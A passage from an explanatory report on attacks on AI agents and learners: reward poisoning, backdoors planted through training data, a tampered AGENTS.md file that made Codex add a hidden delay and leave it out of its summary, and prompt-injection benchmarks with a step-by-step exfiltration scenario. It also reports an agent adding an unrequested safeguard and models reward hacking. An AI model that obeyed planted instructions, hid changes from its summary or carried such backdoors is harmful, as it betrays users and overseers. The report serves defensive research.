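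The theorem states that an attack can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than T if and only if ε* is greater than zero. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. If ε* is zero or negative, the cost of a successful attack grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no special defences. Calculating ε* is a convex optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. A defender who knows the process can therefore run the same test as an attacker.

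In the two-action case, whether an attack can succeed with little tampering depends on how the learner describes the actions, even when the true rewards are the same. If each action has its own weight, the attacker can lower the first weight without changing the second, and little tampering is needed. But suppose the learner estimates both rewards by multiplying a single feature, speed, by one weight. The first action has a speed of 1.0, the second has a speed of 0.6, and the true weight is 1. To keep the second action's reward at 0.6, the attacker has to leave the weight at 1, and the first action is then still worth 1.0. This gives ε* = 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so no attack can succeed with little tampering.

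The proof works in both directions. If ε* is positive, the attacker uses the new weights to calculate a false reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. If ε* is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues suppose that an attack could succeed with little tampering and derive a contradiction. The learner would have received mostly true rewards for the target actions, and its own estimates would supply weights that meet the attacker's conditions with a margin of at least zero. A separate argument covers ε* = 0.

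Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theorem on three simulated control tasks, including one where the attacker wants a running robot to run backwards. Since real tasks are rarely linear, they trained linear approximations and calculated ε* for each. The attacker achieved the goal in 97% to 100% of environments where ε* was positive, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of those where it was not. Each training run produces a different approximation, so the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

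### Attacking without knowing the rewards

A white-box attacker knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and so can calculate the smallest change that works. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula. The attacker lowers the reward for each unwanted action by that action's advantage over the target action, plus a safety margin that is larger for states the learner seldom visits. In the two-action case, the advantage is 0.4 and a margin of 0.1 brings the change to 0.5. The paper also cites an earlier attack that sees the learner's current estimates and adapts to them, which can impose a target policy exponentially faster than an attack that does not adapt.

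The paper's own attack, U2, is a two-phase black-box attack on a series of learners with the same task, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a different user. For the first few learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, whatever the action. No action looks better than any other, so the learners keep trying them all while the attacker records the true rewards and the changes of state. The attacker uses these records to narrow down what the process could be, then chooses reward changes that would work in every process still consistent with the data and applies them to the remaining learners.

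The number of learners needed for exploration grows only logarithmically with the total, so exploration adds little to the average cost when there are many learners. In the second phase, the attacker's cost stays close to that of the white-box attack, and longer exploration can bring it closer. Keeping the rewards secret is therefore a weak defence against an attacker with enough learners to experiment on.

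U2 still needs a lot of access. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can overwrite every reward. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a shopping site's ranking system. Such a seller could not normally change the feedback from genuine customers, so the theorem probably overstates what the seller could do.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a black-box attack whose cost grows roughly as T^(3/4) under several further conditions. If their procedure finds no attack, the process may still be unsafe, because a different method might succeed.

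### Why the theorems do not transfer directly to language models

The theorems assume an agent that learns from rewards as it works, but language-model agents often run with fixed parameters. An attacker who wants to falsify rewards has to gain access to the developer's training runs or find an agent that continues to learn from feedback.

Other assumptions fail during training. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the set of states is finite and that the learner has some chance of visiting every state under any policy. A language-model agent's state includes all the text in its context, so the agent rarely encounters the same state twice. There is also no guarantee that a language model's mistakes will become rare. It begins reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from earlier training, and if it never tries the action that the attacker wants, false rewards cannot reinforce that action.

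The sum of the changes to rewards is also a poor measure of an attack's difficulty when developers train language models with verifiable rewards, as they often do for mathematics and programming. As *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) explains, a verification function replaces the usual reward model, and the language model earns a reward only when its answer is verifiably correct. An attacker who alters this function once can change thousands of rewards.

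The agent being trained may also do the tampering, if it learns that interfering with the checker brings more reward than doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes copying only the agent's expected outputs into a separate workspace and checking them there. This keeps the agent away from the checker's files, but the copied files can still be designed to make the checker return a wrong result.

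An attacker may not need to change the reward function. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor by adding a small amount of poisoned data to the training set, without changing the verifier. During training, the model earned positive rewards for harmful responses and negative rewards for refusals. This is training data contamination under the table's definitions because the attacker edits D, even though the damage comes through the rewards.

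The theorems show that efficiency can make a learner easier to attack, and that some targets are much harder to impose than others. They don't estimate how many false rewards it would take to change a language model's behaviour.

### A tampered instruction file

Coding agents provide an example of an edited rule. Many of them look in a software project for a text file, commonly called AGENTS.md, that describes how the developers want them to work. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that the agent loads these files before it starts work, applies them for the whole session and treats them as trusted instructions.

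NVIDIA's security testers describe an attack on Codex in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a post from April 2026. They wrote a malicious software library and a simple program that depended on it. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. While Codex was working, the library ran, detected that it was inside Codex and created an instruction file. Codex followed the instructions, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving it out of its summary. It also left a comment in the code that led the software summarising the change to omit the delay. The attack worked even though Codex had no internet access during the task.

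The attacker in this test could already run code on the machine, because the project had installed their library. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not add significantly to the risk from a malicious library, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment but considered the attack a new form of an existing risk. The library could have caused a delay by itself, but with the agent's help the delay becomes part of the project's own code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library.

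Another experiment suggests that coding agents readily follow malicious files. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task, using 471 known attack commands. The agents complied in 96.1% and 74.0% of runs. An agent counted as complying even if it only said it would run the command, so the share of commands that ran may have been much lower.

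### Is a tampered file a poisoned rule or an injected prompt?

Security guidance tends to treat tampered instruction files as prompt injection. NVIDIA calls its attack an indirect injection, and Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* lists code repositories, proposed code changes and a rules file as places where an attacker can hide instructions. A good argument for this view is that the file reaches the model as text and has an effect only if the model follows it. In the formula a = r(f_θ(s, x)), the attacker has changed s, but any spending limits or permission checks in r are still in place.

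The argument for calling it a poisoned rule is that an instruction file, unlike a web page, carries the owner's authority. A filter may catch an injection in a web page by looking for commands, but it cannot simply reject commands in an instruction file, because legitimate instruction files are full of them.

An attack's duration is not enough to classify it as prompt injection or data poisoning. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies prompt injection as a transient attack on a finished model by a third party, and data poisoning as a persistent attack on learning through the supply chain. NVIDIA's attack acts on a finished model, like prompt injection, but it comes through the supply chain, like data poisoning, and can persist because the library can recreate the file each time it runs.

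*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows that a written instruction can fail to control an agent. Four coding agents received the same 278-word rules file. One line told them to add a safeguard that the tasks did not ask for, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. The fourth added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

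Dhuri also put a gate, a filter with no model in it, in front of a mock online service. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. Two of them came from an agent that had the rules file. These numbers are too small to show whether the file discouraged attempts, but they illustrate how a rule that a model interprets differs from one that ordinary code enforces, and only the second kind, here the gate, belongs entirely to r.

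The most useful way to classify these attacks is again by what the attacker edited. Changing a file that the owner has designated as the agent's rules is decision rule poisoning, even though the rule works through the model, while putting the same words in an email or a code comment is prompt injection. NVIDIA's test contains both, since the library tampered with the agent's instructions and the comment then made the summary misleading. The instruction file is a borderline case because the library created it instead of altering an existing one, so the attacker added a rule where the agent looks for rules but left the owner's own rules unchanged.

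### Protecting rules

The most direct protection is to restrict who can change the rule. NVIDIA recommends limiting which files an agent can read and write, especially instruction files, and using security software to enforce the limits. The limits also have to cover everything the agent runs. Dartmouth points out that coding agents have the same system permissions as their users, and a malicious library can inherit them. A company can keep a payment threshold on a separate system that the agent can read but not change. Somebody must still be able to update it, so an insider or a stolen administrator account remains a danger.

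**Signing** can reveal unauthorised changes. The owner uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file's contents, and the agent's software rejects any file whose signature does not match. This would block NVIDIA's attack only if the software also rejected unsigned files and checked again after the library had run, since the malicious file did not exist when the task began. The check must also run somewhere the attacker's code cannot reach. A signature proves who approved a rule, but that person may have been careless or dishonest.

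Review by a second person can catch a bad rule before anyone signs it, but it works less well for the agent's output. In NVIDIA's test, the summary omitted the delay, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find it. When OpenAI asked whether a reviewer would see the change in the code, NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits. In its post, NVIDIA argues that people are unlikely to keep pace as agents write more code. In separate guidance, it warns that users who must approve many actions may get into the habit of approving them without looking.

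Owners can also set alerts for unexpected changes to instruction files. They can pin each library to an exact version so that a compromised update is not installed automatically, but this does not help if the pinned version is already malicious.

These measures protect written rules better than learned ones. A developer can sign the code that calculates rewards, but the signature stays valid when a seller supplies that code with fake reviews. For learned rules, *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a defense that assumes the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker leaves the policies they had to suppress scoring exactly a chosen margin below the target policy. The learner can use this pattern to work out which true rewards are plausible, then choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible case.

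In a small example with four states, this policy scored 0.03 under the true rewards, while the best policy would have scored 0.34. The policy is guaranteed to score at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, provided the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary. An attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to change them more.

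## Training experiments with contaminated data

Researchers can test the effects of training data contamination directly by training one model on clean data and another on the same data plus a known amount of bad examples. In most of these experiments, a small amount creates a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. However, the models are much smaller than those in commercial agents. Results also conflict on whether the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data.

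### How bad examples reach a model

Pre-training data comes mostly from public web pages, so anyone who can edit or comment on a page can add to the data gathered. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) starts from an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. It concludes that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of a pre-training dataset.

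Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text from public comments would get through. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced the comments in their own copies with poisoned ones. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed typical filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

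0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting software. Advertisements would not work, because their content does not appear in the text crawlers extract.

Recordings of agents are another source of training data. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model doing tasks on websites or with tools, then train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the recordings. Anyone who controls a page or tool that the teacher uses can influence what the student learns.

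At the training stage, the attacker can supply a dataset, or a pre-trained model that already has a backdoor, which the developer puts directly into the training run. For the developer who downloads it, a backdoored model is closer to model poisoning than to contamination.

### How a model learns a trigger

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters slightly on each example, making the model more likely to give the recorded answer for that input. In the invoice example, the accomplice's fakes make the model more likely to trust fraudulent-looking bills, while the honest examples of fraud make it less likely to. The model can fit both sets of examples by trusting bills that carry the unusual reference code and judging all others as before. No honest example contains the code, so none trains the model to distrust it.

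This also explains why performance on ordinary invoices barely changes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how poisoning affected models they trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned up to 0.1% of that text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. Clean agents never produced it even when the trigger was present.

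One of the two triggers was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Such a path is unusual on most computers but routine on some, so the victim's own request can set off the backdoor. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file path, and on 10.5% of those with the planted string. The rates for a single try are much lower. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 tries would correspond to about 8% per try, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93.

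The most effective poisoned documents only stated the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Others imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and answers with the command. With the file path as the trigger, the plain statements achieved 92.7% and the imitation conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response, whereas a false belief survives because nothing in the clean data corrects it.

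### Malice in Agentland

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three entry points for an attacker: a supplied dataset, a supplied model, and the environment in which a teacher model records its sessions. They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers by looking up records and changing orders, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. The attacker wants the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appears, and to work normally otherwise. The attacker is grey-box and knows the agent's input format and available actions, but not its parameters.

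**A supplied dataset.** For τ-Bench, the researchers had a large model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept the successful sessions to obtain 4,000 clean samples. They then added poisoned sessions in which a customer's record contains a harmless-looking notice that serves as the trigger, and the agent sends the customer's data to the attacker before finishing the task.

With 40 poisoned samples, the trained agent never leaked data. With 80, it leaked data in 1.02% of tasks, and with 100, equal to 2.5% of the clean samples, it did so in 97.13%. In the WebArena experiment, which used about 45,000 clean samples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned samples (0.5%), and at 454 (1%) the attack success rate was 99.1%. The poisoned agents' task success rate stayed close to that of agents trained on clean data.

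The web agent learned a natural-language trigger far more easily than a random one. At a 5% poison rate in WebArena, a 100-token trigger of ordinary text succeeded 98.2% of the time, against 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Results also depended on the attacker's goal. When the researchers trained the agent to visit the attacker's website rather than leak data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but task success fell to 5%, which an owner would soon notice.

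Boisvert and colleagues next tested supplied models that were already heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They fine-tuned these models on thousands of clean samples, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena.

Reinforcement learning did not remove a backdoor either. Three rounds of training on clean tasks raised the task success of a τ-Bench model with a 5% poison rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the training could not penalise the leak.

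The researchers tested four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content, as a defence against the poisoned datasets. The most sensitive one caught only 7.8% of the poisoned τ-Bench samples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because genuine retail sessions contain many addresses and card details. Another defence looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It caught every attack on the supplied models, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena samples. Ordinary tasks looked abnormal because its calibration samples differed from the agent's real work.

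Boisvert and colleagues say the guardrails failed because they judged inputs and outputs in isolation. Many agents send data to servers as part of their normal work, so a guardrail needs the user's request and the earlier steps to tell when doing so is wrong.

### When one attack fills two rows

The third entry point, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, combines prompt injection with training data contamination. The attacker hides an instruction i in a web page or a tool's reply. The teacher follows it and takes the action a† = r(f(s + i, x)), which is prompt injection as the table defines it. The developer adds the recorded session to the training data, which changes D to D′. The training data contamination then changes the student's parameters to θ′, as the student learns from D′ to take the same action when it sees the same text.

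On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log sessions for compliance, and 200 of the 4,000 recorded samples were poisoned. On WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 samples were poisoned, even though other models had screened the sessions for plausibility and quality. At evaluation, the researchers gave the trained student model the same injected text that had worked on the teacher model. The attack success rate was 100% on τ-Bench and 91.65% on WebArena.

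The student may simply have been open to prompt injection from the start, without learning anything from training. Boisvert and colleagues tested the injection on a student with no fine-tuning and found success rates of 17% on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Most of the effect on τ-Bench, and about half of it on WebArena, therefore came after training. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill with tools, since fine-tuning also raised task success from 22.61% to 43.77% on τ-Bench and from 0.60% to 16.27% on WebArena. A student trained on clean sessions would therefore be a better comparison for this purpose.

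The attack belongs in both rows because it uses both an order in x and a change in θ. Removing the injected text would stop the leak, and on τ-Bench a model without the bad training would usually ignore it. Contamination does not always require control of training data. Here the attacker needs only resource control over a page or tool that the teacher uses, and the developer's own system then writes the bad examples.

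### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets make contamination harder. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

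The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable breakdown, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The share this represents depends on the size of the training set:

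- For the 600-million-parameter model, 420,000 out of 12 billion tokens is 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000.
- For the 13-billion-parameter model, 420,000 out of 260 billion tokens is 0.00016%, or one token in about 619,000.

The second training set is nearly 22 times larger. If success depended on the share of contaminated documents, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 of them for the larger model.

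Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. In support of this, putting many poisoned examples into each update raised the total number of poisoned examples required.

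### Counts and shares

Other studies report the dose as a percentage. In tests of their planted string, Hu and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. At the lowest dose, the agent still produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. The rate was lower, at 0.8%, when the dose was twenty times higher. The researchers attribute this difference to chance because they trained only one model at each dose.

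| Experiment | Bad examples | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, planted string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, planted string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Command on 20.0% of prompts in 32 tries |
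| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | Data leak in 97.1% of tasks |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | 454 | 1% | Data leak in 99.1% of tasks |

The 250-document figure is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but it had a much weaker effect. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to produce one exact command and survive several stages of clean training, which is harder than producing gibberish straight after pre-training. Boisvert and colleagues' two experiments don't exactly fit either a fixed number or a fixed proportion of poisoned examples. WebArena had about 11 times as much clean data as τ-Bench, but needed at most 4.5 times as many poisoned examples for an attack success rate near 100%. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount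 of clean data.

The number of poisoned examples is the better measure when the poison has a distinctive trigger, since extra clean data without the trigger does little to contradict it. Their share of the training data is more useful when clean examples contradict what the poison teaches. If an accomplice wants the invoice model to trust one supplier in general, every example that correctly labels that supplier's bad bills weakens the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that hid a preference in ordinary-looking answers, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share.

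An experiment can separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the data only if it varies the amount of clean data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor attack on agents that always succeeded with 156 poisoned and 156 clean samples but was weaker with 31 poisoned and 156 clean, especially on Qwen models. Both the number and the share of poisoned samples fell, so either could explain the weaker attack.

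### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Both measures assume that clean data doesn't help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that appear only after someone adds clean data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German, but earlier work had shown that a model trained on such data (the student) can pick up traits of the model that wrote it if both start from the same model. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user, the student answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean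 data led to German in at most 4.0% of answers.

The poisoned lists leave it unclear whether the German goes with number lists or with Michael. Number lists are the more prominent feature, so the student ties the trait to them, and it does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves Michael as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows in conversation when the trigger is present:

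L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training also penalises large changes to the model. This penalty works like adding imaginary examples without the trait, where a is the number that contain only the task and c is the number that contain only the trigger. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is then about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while unrelated examples (q = 0) leave it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25% however much clean data there is.

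The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the tests used to judge its work, under a system prompt that asked for reward hacking. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When 80% of the training set was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

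These results may be compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning sets already contained a contrast. For every poisoned example, the sets included a harmful request without the trigger, and the model learned to refuse these requests. Clean data is not always necessary, however, since one model in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it separately may find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data.

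### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' largest had 4 billion. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are far larger, and the evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same poisoned data, and the success rate with the file path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and also found the larger ones more susceptible. On τ-Bench, the success rate rose from 47.04% at 3 billion parameters to 99.68% at 7 billion, then stayed level up to 32 billion.

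Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They poisoned pre-training data to make models prefer one company to another, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This poison had no trigger, so clean fine-tuning may have weakened it more easily. Larger size could therefore make some attacks easier and others harder. A trend among small models is also weak evidence about much larger ones.

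Frontier developers also train their models differently from the models in these experiments. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training after the pre-training stage, and further clean pre-training slowly weakened a related backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested later training, but with a public recipe. Commercial developers use private data and often add an intermediate stage with more high-quality text, and it is unknown whether a backdoor would survive this training. Most of these experiments also concern simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or one fixed command. They do not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that makes an agent write a different subtle flaw into each program it edits.

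The experiments also make the attacker's job easier by putting poison directly into the training set. Poison on the web may not reach training intact, because developers sometimes use a model to rewrite web text first. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document attack, but about two-thirds of false claims survived. The experiments also make backdoors easier to find, because the researchers know which trigger to test. A developer who finds no backdoor in a frontier model may not have tried the right trigger.

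### Provenance and filtering

Provenance is a record of where each example came from and who could have changed it. It helps most with supplied datasets and models, where a developer can refuse an unknown source or later trace a fault to one supplier. Hu and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to anonymous web text. But a record that names only the supplier would not reveal environment poisoning, because the developer's own teacher produced the sessions. It would also have to list the pages and tools the teacher used.

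Filtering prevents a backdoor only if it leaves too few poisoned examples to create one. In the τ-Bench experiment with supplied data, cutting the poisoned samples from 100 to 80 would have almost eliminated the attack, but an attacker who expects a filter can supply more. The guardrail model that did best on the poisoned web sessions caught 69.3% of them and flagged no clean ones. More than 370 poisoned sessions would still remain, well above the 225 at which a backdoor first appeared in the supplied-data experiment.

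The chance of finding bad examples by hand depends on how common they are. If 1% of samples are bad, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If one in 619,000 is bad, the reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million for the same chance, and would still have to recognise the bad example. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass screening and still make a model behave harmfully.

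Filtering can fail even without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini picked up from a teacher model during fine-tuning. For two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where deleting the examples did not help but replacing the answers with another teacher model's did. This is another reason to record which model wrote each example. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing templates and tags that reveal an example's source before mixing datasets, so that these markers cannot act as triggers.

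Because no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. A rule that blocks unknown servers would stop the leak that Boisvert and colleagues trained into their agents, even if the owner never discovered the trigger. It would not stop a backdoor that uses a permitted channel, such as the company's own email.

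## Tests of prompt injection on working agents

Prompt injection, unlike training data contamination, works on a finished agent and often requires only an email or a web page. Researchers measure it by running agents in simulated offices, banks and shops, planting instructions in the material the agents read, and counting how often the agents follow them. Attack success rates range from almost zero to more than half, depending on the model, the software around it, the route of the attack and the attacker's persistence.

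### Why models obey text they should only read

Agent software joins a session's instructions and data into one string. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software sends the whole string to the model again at every step of the loop. An instruction that the agent read at step 2 is therefore still in its input at steps 3 and 4, when the model chooses further actions.

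Instructions to a language model also have no fixed grammar. They can be orders, polite requests, items on a to-do list or statements that company policy requires something. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack made up of three harmless-looking texts. An email adds a task to change the user's emergency contact, a chat message adds a task to send that contact a deposit, and a calendar note asks the agent to work through the to-do list. An agent that follows all three sends money to the attacker, but a filter that examined each text separately would be unlikely to flag any of them.

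### From a planted page to a tool call

Suppose the invoice agent looks at a supplier's website before it pays a bill, and the attacker controls the site. An indirect attack, in which the attacker plants the instruction instead of typing it as a user, would proceed as follows:

1. The attacker adds a passage to the site telling any AI system that reads it to email the company's supplier list to an outside address.
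2. An employee asks the agent to pay this week's bills. The request is legitimate, and the attacker has no contact with the employee or the agent.
3. The model proposes opening the supplier's site. The program around the model fetches the page and adds its text to the session.
4. The model receives the session as one string and treats the passage as part of its job. Its next output is a call to the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient.
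5. The program receives a correctly formed call to a permitted tool, and executes it.
6. The model returns to the bills and pays them, so the employee sees a finished task.

The attack can fail because the agent never opens the page, the model ignores the passage, or a rule blocks outside addresses. In the DTap experiments, an automated judge reviews each failed attack to find out whether the agent missed the injection or rejected it, which determines whether the attacker needs to improve its location or its wording.

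### How a test works

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, contains 97 legitimate tasks and 36 injected ones in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The tester pairs each legitimate task with the injected tasks for the same setting and runs the agent. Code then checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The tester also runs the legitimate tasks without an attack to see how well the agent normally works.

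The attack success rate means little without these other measures, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it flags a possible injection. The detector stopped every attack on an agent that used GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 7.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% without the detector. Weak models can look secure for the same reason. In DTap's customer-records tests, only 9.3% of indirect attacks succeeded against an agent that used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, but the agent completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks.

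AgentDojo's scoring code also makes mistakes. It recorded 160 successful attacks on an undefended agent, but Costa and colleagues counted 152 when they inspected them by hand.

### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

DTap simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in 14 fields of work. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that tries an injection, checks whether it worked and revises it, up to ten times. They ran it against an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then replayed a selection of the successful attacks unchanged against eight other agents. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that runs the model's loop and tools.

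| Harness and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
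| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but their figures show that OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect ones. When the researchers gave the agents the same malicious goals as plain requests, almost all of them refused. The attacks therefore succeeded because of their wording and placement, not because the agents generally accepted such goals.

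The harness made a large difference. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6% and lowered success on ordinary tasks by two percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the timing of tool calls partly explains this. OpenAI's and Google's harnesses tend to send several calls at once, and their agents often refused a harmful action only after carrying it out. OpenClaw and Claude Code make one call at a time, which gives the model a chance to stop.

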